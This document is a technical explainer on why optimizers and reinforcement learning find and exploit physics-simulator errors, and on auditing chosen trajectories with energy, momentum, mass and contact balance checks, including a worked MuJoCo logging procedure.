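# Checking conservation laws and physical invariants on trajectories chosen by an optimizer

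## Why optimizers find the errors in a physics simulator

A physics simulator is a program that predicts motion. It takes the current state of a system (the positions and velocities of its parts) and the actions applied to it, such as motor torques, and computes the state a moment later. Engineers use simulators to design robots and their controllers because simulated falls don't damage hardware and one computer can run thousands of trials in parallel. Programmers write some simulators by hand from the laws of mechanics. Others are neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the next state.

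The design often comes from a second program, an *optimizer*, which searches for the actions, controller or body shape with the highest score in the simulator, such as the gait that covers the most ground in ten seconds. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that one simulation run produces. Every simulator has errors, and sometimes the winning trajectory scores highly only because of one of them. Such a trajectory is called an *exploit*, and a real machine will not reproduce it. One way to look for exploits is to check whether energy, momentum or mass appears or vanishes without a cause in the chosen trajectories.

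### What happens in one time step

A rigid-body simulator treats every part as a solid that does not bend, and advances time in small increments, often of a few milliseconds. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, from the manual of a physics engine common in robotics research, lists 25 stages for each increment. Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* pages, which describe another engine, group a rigid step into forward dynamics, collision detection and a constraint solve. With the final update of the state, that makes four jobs:

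1. *Collision detection.* The program works out which bodies touch or overlap. With n shapes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so cheap tests first discard the pairs that are far apart.
2. *Forces.* The program adds up gravity, motor forces, springs, damping and drag, and computes the acceleration that the bodies would have if nothing touched.
3. *Contact response.* The contact solver computes the forces that push touching bodies apart and resist sliding, and corrects the acceleration.
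4. *Integration.* The program carries the motion across the time step h. In a standard scheme the new velocity is the old velocity plus h times the acceleration, and the new position is the old position plus h times the new velocity.

Each job involves approximations. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces an irregular mesh with its convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would give, so the hollow of a cup counts as solid unless the user builds the cup from several convex pieces. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, a ball falling at 5 metres per second moves 2.5 centimetres per step and may already be inside the floor when the contact solver first acts on it. If the solver then pushes too hard, the ball leaves faster than it arrived. According to MuJoCo's current documentation, an integration scheme that handles the turning forces in a spinning body explicitly (from the old velocity alone)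 can add energy to fast-spinning, asymmetric bodies until the simulation diverges. The engine's recommended integrator now includes a correction for free-floating bodies. A smaller time step reduces most integration errors but slows the simulation.

A learned simulator uses a network's predictions for all four jobs, and an ordinary network has no term that enforces energy conservation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that learned simulators are reliable mainly within their training regime and obey conservation laws only approximately unless designers build those laws into the architecture.

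### What the search selects

Optimizers come in several forms. A planner simulates many candidate action sequences from the current state and carries out the best one. Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a function (usually a neural network) that maps each state to an action, after each batch of simulated runs to raise its score. An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, drops the low scorers and varies the rest. The search can be very large. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained each walking policy on 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps in each of 500 updates, or about 205 million simulated steps per policy.

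Whatever the method, the search has access only to the simulated score. Write that score as a sum:

simulated score = true score + error

A candidate can reach the top because its true score is high or because its error is large and positive, and the optimizer cannot distinguish these cases from the sum alone.

Suppose an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 simulated gaits, each of which would carry the real robot 10 metres. Suppose also that the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre. The simulator is then right on average, but the largest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winning gait scores about 11.6 metres. The extra 1.6 metres is entirely simulator error. This expected excess grows with the number of candidates, from 0.8 metres with 10 to 2.4 metres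 with a million.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is real. If the true distances vary around 10 metres with the same half-metre standard deviation, the winner scores about 12.3 metres in simulation and covers about 11.1 in reality. Its gait is better than average, but by only about half as much as in simulation.

Statisticians and operations researchers know this effect well. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to the "Optimizer's Curse" of Smith and Winkler (2006), and *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same reasoning to physics simulators under the name "simulation optimization bias". The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, so the effect can occur even when the simulator's errors are unbiased.

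Errors from a bug in a contact solver are more likely to be rare and large than bell-shaped, which makes the problem worse. A simulator can then be accurate to millimetres on typical motion but wrong by metres on the motion the optimizer returns. Suppose the simulator is exact for 999 of the 1,000 gaits but overestimates the distance by 5 metres for the last one, because a foot strikes the floor at an odd angle and the solver throws the robot forward. The average error is only 5 millimetres, and an engineer who tests 20 gaits at random has a 2% chance of including the faulty one. But the optimizer will almost always pick it, since it scores about 15 metres and the best of the others scores about 11.6.

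Most optimizers improve one candidate step by step, following the slope of the simulated score, which is the slope of the true score plus the slope of the error. Once no real improvements remain, the error alone determines the direction. Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together in 1994, warned that energy leaks and even round-off errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Creatures evolved later by other researchers did exploit such errors.

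The selection argument doesn't show that an optimizer will inevitably find a simulator's errors. Many errors lower the score, and an optimizer moves away from those. A short search may also miss an error that would raise the score, such as a bug triggered only by an exact sequence of forty contacts. The argument does show that selection pushes the optimizer towards errors that raise the score, and that this pressure grows with the amount of search and the size of the largest such errors.

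### Accurate on recordings, wrong on the chosen motion

Singh's audit examined learned simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, trained on recordings of steady trotting. Singh rebuilt a published simulator, confirmed that three rebuilt versions predicted held-out recordings accurately, and trained a walking policy in each. All three policies scored higher in imagination (rollouts in a learned simulator) than a policy trained in the originally released model (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07). But in an independent physics model, the three policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the released model fell in 10%.

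Much of this is explained by the recordings, which contain 10,000 time steps and no falls. The networks therefore had no example of failure to learn from, and at most 0.2% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies had also gone beyond what the recordings covered. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' walking policy.

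Broader data did not solve the problem in Singh's study, although *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) treats such errors as a matter of data coverage. Singh used 6 million transitions that included stumbling and random motion. One of the resulting simulators predicted the test physics better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, yet policies trained in it did not walk. Singh traces part of this failure to mistakes in the training set-up, so it is only weak evidence against broader data, but it does count against using average prediction error to certify a simulator. The study is also limited because its "truth" was a physics model that Singh built by hand, and no policy ran on hardware.

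### A formal definition of an exploitable model

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, put the problem in terms of rankings. They compare two *transition models*, which give the probability of each next state after each action. One model is the true world and the other is the simulator. The value J of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted. The two models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

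J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π).

In words, the world prefers one policy and the simulator prefers the other.

Their main theorem shows that two models are exploitable on any policy set that contains some policy together with all its slight variations, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value or the two models rank all policies identically. The proof compares how the two values change as the policy changes. If at any point some small change of policy raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies on either side of that point form an inverted pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two values always rise together, so the models must rank all policies identically, which is one of the two exceptions. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best.

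As a practical warning the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because an inversion of any size counts, however harmless. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a graded version, in which both models must disagree by more than a margin ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they prove that no such disagreement exists as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, stays at or below

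H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities (the total variation distance), over all states and actions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

This guarantee is of little use for a conventional physics engine. The proofs cover systems with finitely many states, and δ penalizes even small errors by a deterministic program heavily. An engine that puts a foot one millimetre out of place gives all its probability to a wrong state, so δ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to two steps for the same ε. An inversion also differs from an exploit as defined above, because it concerns the ranking of two policies, while an exploit is a single trajectory whose score would not be repeated in the real world. In the first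 example with 1,000 equally good gaits, the winner's score is inflated by 1.6 metres, but there is no inversion because the true scores are tied.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

If the worst error matters rather than the average one, a developer can train the simulator on its worst errors. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) frame this training as a game in which an adversarial policy is trained to maximize the difference between its simulated and real values, while the simulator's parameters are adjusted to shrink that difference. They prove that the largest difference is at most a constant times the best return in a modified task, where the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error. Searching for exploits therefore becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

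In five control tasks, the method cut prediction error in sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with conventional training on data that under-represented those regions. On the pendulum task, error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so the method would have looked worse if judged only by average accuracy. In a further experiment on four tasks, policies trained entirely inside the resulting simulators came close to the best achievable return, while a conventional baseline failed on three.

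The method needs access to the real system. That last experiment used up to a million steps of it, though the "real" system was itself a simulation. The method also protects scores without enforcing physical laws. Dann and colleagues argue that full physical fidelity is an inefficient goal for a model of limited capacity, so a simulator that passes their test may still create energy wherever this does not affect the score.

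Many engineers have no such access and must decide whether to believe a winning trajectory from a finished simulator. Running the trajectory on the robot is slow and may destroy the robot. Rerunning it in the same simulator doesn't help. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model used to train a policy cannot certify that policy by itself, because the policy was trained against the same errors that an audit would need to catch. Conservation laws are independent of the simulator and hold for every real motion, whatever its score. An engineer who knows the masses and the applied forces can test them on the recorded trajectory without a robot or a second simulator. Such a test may reveal an exploit that relies on motion real physics forbids.

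## Conserved quantities, balance laws and constraints

An *invariant* is a relation that every real motion of a machine satisfies. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses three kinds: state constraints, conserved quantities and balance laws. Each kind needs different data, and a check that treats one kind as another will flag correct motion.

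### Three kinds of invariant

A *state constraint* is a relation that every admissible state satisfies on its own. If a rigid link of length L joins the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), then at every moment

(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² − L² = 0,

whatever the motors do. Some constraints are inequalities, such as the rule that the gap between two solid bodies is never negative. A single snapshot is enough to test a state constraint, because the engineer knows the correct value in advance.

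Some constraints hold automatically. An engine that stores joint angles computes each link's position from them, so no simulated motion can violate a joint, as *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov) points out. Testing link lengths in such an engine reveals nothing. The test is useful in engines that store every body's position separately, where a joint can come apart.

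A *conserved quantity* is a number computed from the state that stays constant along every true trajectory of an isolated system. If Φ is the rule that carries a state s to the next one, then p is a conserved quantity when

p(Φ(s)) = p(s).

A conserved quantity's value differs from run to run. A frictionless pendulum released from higher up has more energy throughout, so the check has to compare two states of the same run. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael give the example of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with one motor, where a search for expressions that equal zero in every run finds identities such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 = 0 but misses the energy.

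A *balance law* is the rule that a quantity changes only by what flows in, flows out or is converted. Testing it takes two states and a record of the flows between them, such as motor torques, contact forces or feed rates. The part of the change that these flows do not explain is the *residual*:

residual = change in the quantity − known net flow.

When all the flows are zero, the balance law reduces to conservation.

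### Symmetry, gravity and the floor

Conserved quantities come from symmetries. If a group of bodies interact only with one another, shifting the whole group one metre to the left doesn't change the distances between them or their potential energy, the energy stored in their arrangement. Force is the rate at which potential energy falls with position, so if shifting the whole group in some direction leaves the potential energy unchanged, the net force in that direction is zero and the group's momentum in that direction stays constant. Likewise, if turning the whole group leaves the potential energy unchanged, the net turning force is zero and angular momentum stays constant.

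Energy depends on symmetry in time. For a particle of mass m, velocity v and acceleration a in a potential V(x, t), the energy E = ½mv² + V changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(ma + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t.

Newton's second law makes the bracket zero. If the potential does not change with time, the last term is also zero and energy is conserved. Noether (1918), in *Invariant Variation Problems*, proved the general theorem behind these cases, which links conservation laws to continuous symmetries. Mirror reflection is not a continuous symmetry, because nothing can be reflected by a small amount, and it yields no conserved quantity in classical mechanics.

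Gravity breaks the vertical symmetry. Near the ground, a body of mass m at height z has potential energy mgz, where g is the acceleration of free fall. Lifting the body changes its potential energy, and its vertical momentum changes at the rate −mg. The University of Illinois lecture notes *Symmetry Principles and Conservation Laws* caution that momentum isn't conserved just because a falling body obeys the same equation of motion at every height. The potential energy must also stay the same. Horizontal shifts don't change it, so a projectile without air resistance keeps its horizontal momentum, as Utah State University's *Symmetries and Conservation Laws* (2016) shows, along with its angular momentum about a vertical axis.

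A floor pushes upward, and its friction changes both horizontal momentum and spin about the vertical. Sliding friction does not come from a potential energy, so the argument above does not apply to it, even though a large uniform floor looks the same after a sideways shift. Rolling without slipping is a condition on velocities. *Nonholonomic Noetherian symmetries and integrals of the Routh sphere and Chaplygin ball* (2019) derives a conservation law under such conditions only for symmetries that respect them. Shifting a cart forward without turning its wheels would make them skid, which the no-slip condition forbids. The cart's forward momentum can therefore change, and it does when a motor turns the wheels.

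The missing momentum goes into the Earth. The Earth and the robot together would conserve momentum, but a simulator usually treats the floor as immovable and does not store its momentum. A rigid-body simulator does not store heat either, so the mechanical energy that friction converts to heat is missing from the simulator's total.

Typical robots conserve neither energy nor momentum, as Erez and colleagues note in their comparison of five physics engines. A walking robot gains energy from its motors in every stride and loses some in its joints and at each footfall, while gravity and the floor change its momentum. When a robot hand lifts a cup, the hand's push changes the cup's energy and momentum. A check for constant energy and momentum would therefore flag nearly every step of a perfect simulation. Erez and colleagues did test one system that conserves kinetic energy and angular momentum,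 a planar chain of five bodies with frictionless hinges and no collisions.

Some quantities are conserved only for short intervals. If the small effect of air resistance is ignored, gravity is the only external force on a robot during a somersault, so its angular momentum about the centre of mass stays constant from take-off to touchdown. *Humanoid Robot Acrobatics Utilizing Complete Articulated Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) uses this to plan the flight phase of a humanoid's jumps. The motors can still change the robot's energy in the air.

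### The balance laws of an actuated machine

The laws for a robot follow from its equation of motion. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write it as

M(q) q̈ + b(q, q̇) = u + Jᵀf.

Here q lists the joint angles and the positions of free bodies, and dots mark rates of change. M(q) describes the inertia, b collects gravity and velocity-dependent forces, u contains the motor torques and f the contact forces. The matrix J converts q̇ into the velocities v of the contact points. Multiplying both sides by q̇ turns forces into power. With damping in the joints included, the sum over a time interval gives the *energy balance*:

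ΔT + ΔV = W_act + W_ext − D.

The left side is the change in kinetic energy T plus the change in potential energy V, which includes energy stored in springs. W_act is the work done by the actuators, which is torque times joint velocity integrated over time. W_ext is the work done by outside agents, such as a person pushing the robot. D is the energy lost to damping, friction and impacts. Energy lost in sliding against a fixed floor belongs in D, and including it in W_ext as well would count it twice.

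The momentum balances come from the part of the equation that governs the body as a whole. Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, give them as rates. Over an interval Δt, for a robot of total mass m touching its surroundings at points rᵢ with forces fᵢ, they become

Δp = m**g** Δt + Σ ∫ fᵢ dt

Δk = Σ ∫ (rᵢ − c) × fᵢ dt.

The vector p is the linear momentum, k the angular momentum about the centre of mass c, and **g** the downward acceleration of gravity. The integral of a force over time is its *impulse*. Motor torques appear in neither equation, because a motor applies equal and opposite torques to two parts of the robot. Uniform gravity exerts no torque about the centre of mass, so it does not appear in the angular equation. If air drag or a person's hand acts on the robot, the equations must also include its force and its torque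 about c.

For mass the law is

Δm = m_in − m_out.

As the University of Illinois notes put it, mass that disappears from one place must turn up in another. For a single chemical substance, the right side must also include the amount that reactions produce minus the amount they use up.

Energy and momentum need separate checks, because a force can change one without changing the other. Suppose a 20-kilogram robot crouches at rest, pushes off steadily for 0.2 seconds and leaves the ground at 3 metres per second. Its centre of mass rises by 0.3 metres during the push. The robot leaves with 60 newton-seconds of upward momentum, and gravity removed 39 during the push, so the floor must have supplied 99. But the floor did no work, because the feet did not move while it pushed on them. The robot gained at least 90 joules of kinetic energy and 59 joules of potential energy, which must have come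 from the motors (or from springs, if it has any). If the recorded torques and joint speeds account for only 100 joules, at least 49 joules are unexplained, even though the momentum balance is exact.

### One-sided laws

Engineers rarely know the losses D precisely, since friction varies with wear, temperature and dirt. They do know that D is never negative, and dropping it from the energy balance leaves a bound:

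ΔT + ΔV ≤ W_act + W_ext.

Control engineers call a system *passive* if its stored energy can rise by no more than the work supplied to it. In the port-Hamiltonian framework, which describes a machine by its stored energy and the ports through which power enters, this property follows from the form of the equations. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (2026) gives the inequality for power at each instant, and *Structure-preserving discretization for port-Hamiltonian descriptor systems* (2019) gives the inequality summed over time. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses the same energy accounting to find faults in machines.

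The bound can be checked without knowing the friction coefficient, but it detects only spurious gains in energy. For example, a simulated robot that stops impossibly fast on ice would pass, because the error is a loss of energy.

Contact forces obey one-sided laws of their own, which can catch the robot on ice. In the standard model that Beker and colleagues derive, the gap between two bodies is never negative and the normal force, perpendicular to the surfaces, only pushes. At least one of the two is always zero, so bodies that are apart exert no contact force on each other. The friction force f_t along the surface is limited by

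|f_t| ≤ μ f_n,

where f_n is the normal force and μ the friction coefficient. If the surfaces slide, friction reaches this limit and points directly against the sliding velocity v_t, so it removes energy at the rate μ f_n |v_t|. The paper on the physics engine *Kamino* (2026) describes this as the choice that takes away the most tangential kinetic energy.

The rule that friction never adds energy applies to the two surfaces together, but friction can speed up one of them. When a 1-kilogram box starts at rest on a conveyor belt moving at 2 metres per second, friction gives it 2 joules of kinetic energy by the time it reaches the belt's speed. The belt's motor supplies 4 joules over that time, and the other 2 become heat. A check on the box alone has to include the belt's work in W_ext, or it will falsely report an exploit.

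A simulated contact can also break the contact law without creating energy. Many robotics simulators simplify the contact equations, and Beker and colleagues show that one such simplification forces a sliding object to separate from the surface. For example, a box sliding at 1 metre per second on a floor with μ = 0.5 has to leave the floor at 0.5 metres per second. In that step the normal force supplies exactly as much power as friction removes, so the contact forces together satisfy the energy bound. To find the error, an engineer has to check the gap between the box and the floor or the box's upward velocity, both of which should be zero.

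### The falling cat

A cat dropped upside down without any spin lands on its feet. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) cites high-speed film from 1960 showing that the turn takes about an eighth of a second, or 8 centimetres of fall. Nothing outside the cat turns it, so its angular momentum stays at zero even as it rotates by 180 degrees.

A simplified cat with two halves and a twisting waist shows how. It first tucks in its front legs and stretches out its rear legs, which makes the rear half, say, four times as hard to turn. It then twists its waist by 100 degrees. The front half turns 80 degrees one way and the rear half 20 degrees the other way, and their angular momenta cancel because 1 × 80 = 4 × 20. Next the cat stretches out its front legs, tucks in the rear ones and untwists. Now the rear half turns 80 degrees in the original direction and the front half turns back by 20. The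 waist is straight again, and both halves have turned by 60 degrees. Three such rounds complete the half-turn. (Real cats also bend their spines.)

Wilczek (2022), in *Gauge Symmetry in Shape Dynamics*, writes the general rule, in suitable coordinates, as

L = I(ω + Ω),

where L is the angular momentum, I the moment of inertia, ω the rotation rate of the body as a whole and Ω the contribution from its changing shape. If L is zero, ω equals −Ω, so the body rotates whenever its shape change contributes angular momentum. The total rotation depends on the sequence of shapes and not on the speed. Even a pentagon of five equal hinged bars can turn in this way, according to *The Equilateral Pentagon at Zero Angular Momentum* (2011).

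The cat passes the angular momentum balance only if the check adds up the angular momentum of every part of its body. If the check treats the cat as one rigid body, the cat's orientation appears to change without a cause. Wensing and colleagues explain that linear momentum always equals the total mass times the velocity of an average position, the centre of mass, but that angular momentum generally has no corresponding average orientation. A robot floating at rest can therefore turn itself around by moving its limbs, but it cannot shift its centre of mass.

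Wilczek points out that energy can change even without outside torques, since muscles or motors do work when they change the body's shape. An engineer who expected constant kinetic energy in free fall would therefore have a second wrong reason to reject the cat's motion.

### The swing

A child can swing higher and higher without being pushed. *Optimal strategies for kiiking* (Bryde, Davenport and Mahadevan, 2023) analyses an extreme form of this, an Estonian sport in which a standing athlete pumps a rigid swing, sometimes about 7 metres long, until it goes over the top. The athlete stands up quickly near the lowest point and squats near the highest.

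The energy comes from the legs. In the model of Bryde and colleagues the athlete is a weight on a pendulum whose length l changes. When the athlete stands up or squats at a steady rate, the force along the swing arm is

F = m(v²/l + g cos θ),

with v the speed along the arc and θ the angle from the vertical. This force is largest at the bottom, where the swing is fastest, and smallest at the top. Standing up at the bottom therefore costs more work than squatting at the top gives back.

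For example, suppose a 50-kilogram rider on a 3-metre swing passes the bottom at 3 metres per second and stands up at once, raising the centre of mass by 20 centimetres. Standing up adds about 131 joules to the swing, 98 as potential energy and 33 as kinetic energy. Squatting at the next high point removes about 80 joules. The net gain of just over 50 joules equals the net work done by the rider's legs, so the energy balance closes.

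Optimizers also find this strategy. Bryde and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy with a reward based partly on energy, and its timing nearly matched the optimum they had computed mathematically. A rapid gain in energy is therefore not enough to identify an exploit, even when the score rewards energy directly.

The example also shows that the recorded actions may not be enough to calculate the work. The policy's action is the rate at which the pendulum changes length, not a force, so calculating W_act requires working out F from the motion and multiplying it by that rate. Many robot simulators have the same problem when the policy commands a position and a lower-level controller supplies the torque. *Swinging a playground swing* (2022) describes a second way to pump, in which a seated rider rotates the body instead of raising it. The balance must then also include the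 work of that rotation.

### A chemical reactor

Mass balances work the same way. If a reactor receives 100 moles of substance A per hour and converts each molecule of A into one molecule of B, then in steady operation the amounts of A and B that leave must add up to 100 moles per hour. If an optimizer adjusts the temperature and flow in a learned model of this reactor and the model predicts 103 moles of B per hour, the residual is at least 3 moles per hour, so the prediction is impossible.

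The qualifier "in steady operation" is needed because a real reactor holding a stock of B could release 103 moles per hour for a while as the stock runs down. A check that left out the stored amount would wrongly flag this. The count also depends on the reaction. If each molecule of A split into two of B, 100 moles of A could yield up to 200 moles of B with no change in mass. Checks on chemical models therefore track atoms or mass, or use combinations of concentrations that stay constant under the reaction equations.

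Suppose instead that the model predicts 99 moles of B per hour with 1 mole of A left over. The total is 100, so the mass balance closes. But a reversible reaction stops short of completion, at an equilibrium that depends on conditions such as temperature. If the equilibrium in this reactor is four molecules of B for each molecule of A, at most 80 of the 100 moles can convert. A catalyst would bring the mixture to equilibrium sooner but would not change the ratio. The prediction is therefore as impossible as the first one, even though it conserves mass. The engineer can catch it with another one-sided law, that the ratio of B to A leaving the reactor cannot exceed 4, but applying this law requires knowing the equilibrium as well as the flows.

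## Computing the energy balance of a trajectory

The energy balance becomes a test once an engineer has a number for every term in it. Solved for the residual R, it reads

R = ΔT + ΔV − W_act − W_ext + D.

In a correct simulation, R stays close to zero. A positive R means the machine gained energy without a source, and a negative R means energy disappeared. Deciding which forces count as known sources and losses is harder than the arithmetic, and a bad choice can bring R to zero even for an exploit.

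### The procedure

1. *Log every physics step.* The log holds the positions, velocities, actuator forces and outside forces, plus the force and location of each contact. A policy usually acts less often than the simulator steps. If it chooses 50 actions per second and the time step is 2 milliseconds, each action spans ten steps, and a log with one entry per action can miss a whole collision.
2. *Compute the energy.* The engineer calculates T + V at each step from the positions and velocities. Many engines report these numbers, but a separate program guards against a mistake in the engine's own formula. Pinocchio, a library for robot dynamics, has functions for kinetic energy and gravitational potential energy. The engineer has to add any energy stored in springs.
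3. *Compute the work.* Over one step, the work of a force is the force times the velocity of the point where it acts, times the time step h. For a motor it is torque times joint velocity times h. The engineer keeps separate running totals for motors, outside pushes, damping, joint limits and contacts.
4. *Subtract.* The change in energy minus the known work is the residual of that step, and the sum over all steps so far is R.
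5. *Normalize.* Dividing R by a typical energy of the motion makes runs of different sizes comparable. One suitable scale is the total work of the motors, with positive and negative work both counted as positive.
6. *Find the jump.* A slow ramp in R suggests *drift*, the gradual build-up of ordinary numerical error, while a sudden jump suggests a single event such as a collision. (How large a jump has to be to matter depends on the simulator's usual error.) The engineer then reloads the state just before the jump and repeats the step to see which bodies touched. MuJoCo's documentation guarantees an identical repeat only with the same software version and computer architecture. The saved state must also include the constraint solver's starting guess.

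The choice of scale in step 5 can hide an exploit. The jumping robot in the earlier example had 49 unexplained joules, which is 49% of the 100 joules its motors supplied. Total energy is a worse scale because it depends on the arbitrary height at which the model sets potential energy to zero. If that height is 10 metres below the floor, the 20-kilogram robot has an extra 1,962 joules throughout, and the 49 joules are only about 2% of the total.

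### A mass on a spring

A mass on a frictionless spring shows how an integration scheme can create energy without any contact or bug. Let the mass be m and the spring's stiffness k, so that the mass oscillates at the angular frequency ω = √(k/m), in radians per second. *Explicit Euler*, the simplest scheme, computes the new position x′ and the new velocity v′ entirely from the old values:

x′ = x + hv

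v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy is E = ½m(v² + ω²x²). After one step it is

E′ = ½m[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²].

Expanding the squares gives the cross terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is

E′ = ½m[v² + ω²x² + h²ω²(v² + ω²x²)] = (1 + h²ω²)E.

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + (hω)², wherever the mass is in its swing.

Suppose m is 1 kilogram, k is 100 newtons per metre and h is 0.01 seconds, so ω = 10. The mass starts at rest with the spring stretched by 10 centimetres, which stores 0.5 joules. In the first step the spring's pull gives the mass a speed of 0.1 metres per second, or 0.005 joules of kinetic energy. But the position update uses the old velocity, which was zero, so the mass hasn't moved and the spring still holds 0.5 joules. The total is now 0.505 joules, 1% more than before. After 100 steps, or one second, it is 1.35 joules. There are no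 motors, outside forces or losses, so the whole gain of 0.85 joules is residual. A plot of R shows a smooth, accelerating rise.

At ω = 1, with the same time step, the energy grows by only 1% in one second. At ω = 10 it grows 2.7-fold, and at ω = 30 about 5,500-fold. Over one second the growth factor is close to e^(hω²), so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent. A smaller time step reduces the exponent only in proportion, so at ω = 10 the energy still grows by about 10% per second with a step of 1 millisecond.

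An optimizer that can change the stiffness of a leg or the rhythm of a gait therefore gains by moving fast. Damping sets a threshold for this. If the damping ratio is ζ (a standard measure, equal to 1 when the mass just fails to oscillate), the same scheme makes the oscillation grow whenever

hω > 2ζ.

With h = 0.01 and ζ = 0.05, the threshold is ω = 10. Designs that oscillate more slowly than this need motors to keep moving, while faster ones are kept moving by energy the integrator adds. A designer who tests the simulator only on slow motion will see oscillations die away as they should.

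MuJoCo's documentation includes explicit Euler only for teaching. The standard scheme described earlier, *semi-implicit Euler*, replaces the position update with x′ = x + hv′. For the spring this small change makes the quantity

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

exactly constant. The last term is never more than hω/2 times the sum of the first two, so as long as hω is below 2 the energy can't grow without limit. In the example with ω = 10 it swings between 0.476 and 0.526 joules forever. An audit of this simulation shows a residual that moves up and down by about 5% and returns.

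### Work has to match the integration scheme

Step 3 of the procedure leaves open which velocity to use, because the velocity changes during the step. The engine's own update settles the question. For a body of mass m under a total force F, semi-implicit Euler changes the velocity by the rule m(v′ − v) = hF. (DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes the same scheme in another robotics engine.) Multiplying both sides by the average velocity gives

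½mv′² − ½mv² = hF(v + v′)/2.

The left side is the change in kinetic energy, so the work is exact if the engineer uses the average of the old and new velocities.

The choice of velocity for computing work matters most in collisions. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball hits the floor at 5 metres per second and the contact solver stops it in one step. The ball loses 12.5 joules. Multiplying the contact force by the old velocity gives a loss of 25 joules, so the residual falsely shows 12.5 joules of created energy. Using the new velocity, which is zero, gives no work, so 12.5 joules seem to vanish. The error is much smaller in smooth motion. If a motor pushes a 1-kilogram block from rest with 10 newtons for one second, in steps of 0.01 seconds, the block gains 50 joules. Using the old velocity gives 49.5 joules, and using the new one gives 50.5.

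For a jointed robot, even the averaged rule leaves a small remainder, because the robot's inertia changes with its posture during the step. This remainder shrinks as the time step does. MuJoCo also has a fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme, which evaluates the forces four times per step, so no single logged force gives the exact work.

Damping needs separate care because several MuJoCo integrators, including the default, compute joint damping from the velocity at the end of the step, while the log holds the damping torque from the start. For a joint with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² and a damping coefficient of 0.5 N·m·s, spinning at 10 radians per second with a step of 2 milliseconds, the logged torque overstates the energy loss by 10%, and the residual shows a small false gain. Recomputing the damping torque from the new velocity removes the discrepancy.

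### What MuJoCo records

MuJoCo stores nearly everything the audit needs in one data structure. The Docs.rs listing for a Rust interface to the engine shows separate fields for springs, damping, fluid forces and gravity compensation.

| Field | Contents | Use in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| qpos, qvel | positions and velocities | T and V |
| energy | potential and kinetic energy | T and V |
| qfrc_actuator | actuator forces at the joints | W_act |
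| qfrc_applied, xfrc_applied | forces that the user adds | W_ext |
| qfrc_damper, qfrc_fluid | damping and fluid forces | D |
| qfrc_gravcomp | forces that cancel a body's weight | a known source only if the real robot has one |
| efc_type, efc_force, efc_vel | type, force and velocity of each active constraint | separate totals for contacts, joint limits and joint friction |

As with the swing, the policy's own output (here the field ctrl) may not be a force, so it cannot replace qfrc_actuator.

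MuJoCo's energy field is off by default. According to the *XML Reference*, it covers gravity and the springs in joints and tendons but leaves out energy in constraints, including contacts. Because MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, some energy disappears from the reported total when a foot lands and sinks in by a millimetre, and part of it may come back as the foot lifts. In that case, an engineer who looks only at the second half of the contact would see the total rise, as if energy had been created.

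The fields read after a step can also belong to different states. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter says that the engine computes energy and forces before it advances the state, so after the step the positions and velocities are new but the energy and forces belong to the previous state. If the engineer pairs them wrongly, a collision produces two opposite spikes in the residual, one step apart. These cancel in the running sum, whereas energy created by an exploit remains. The engine also resets the simulation automatically when it finds invalid or very large numbers. The audit should treat any reset as a failure, since no force explains the change in energy.

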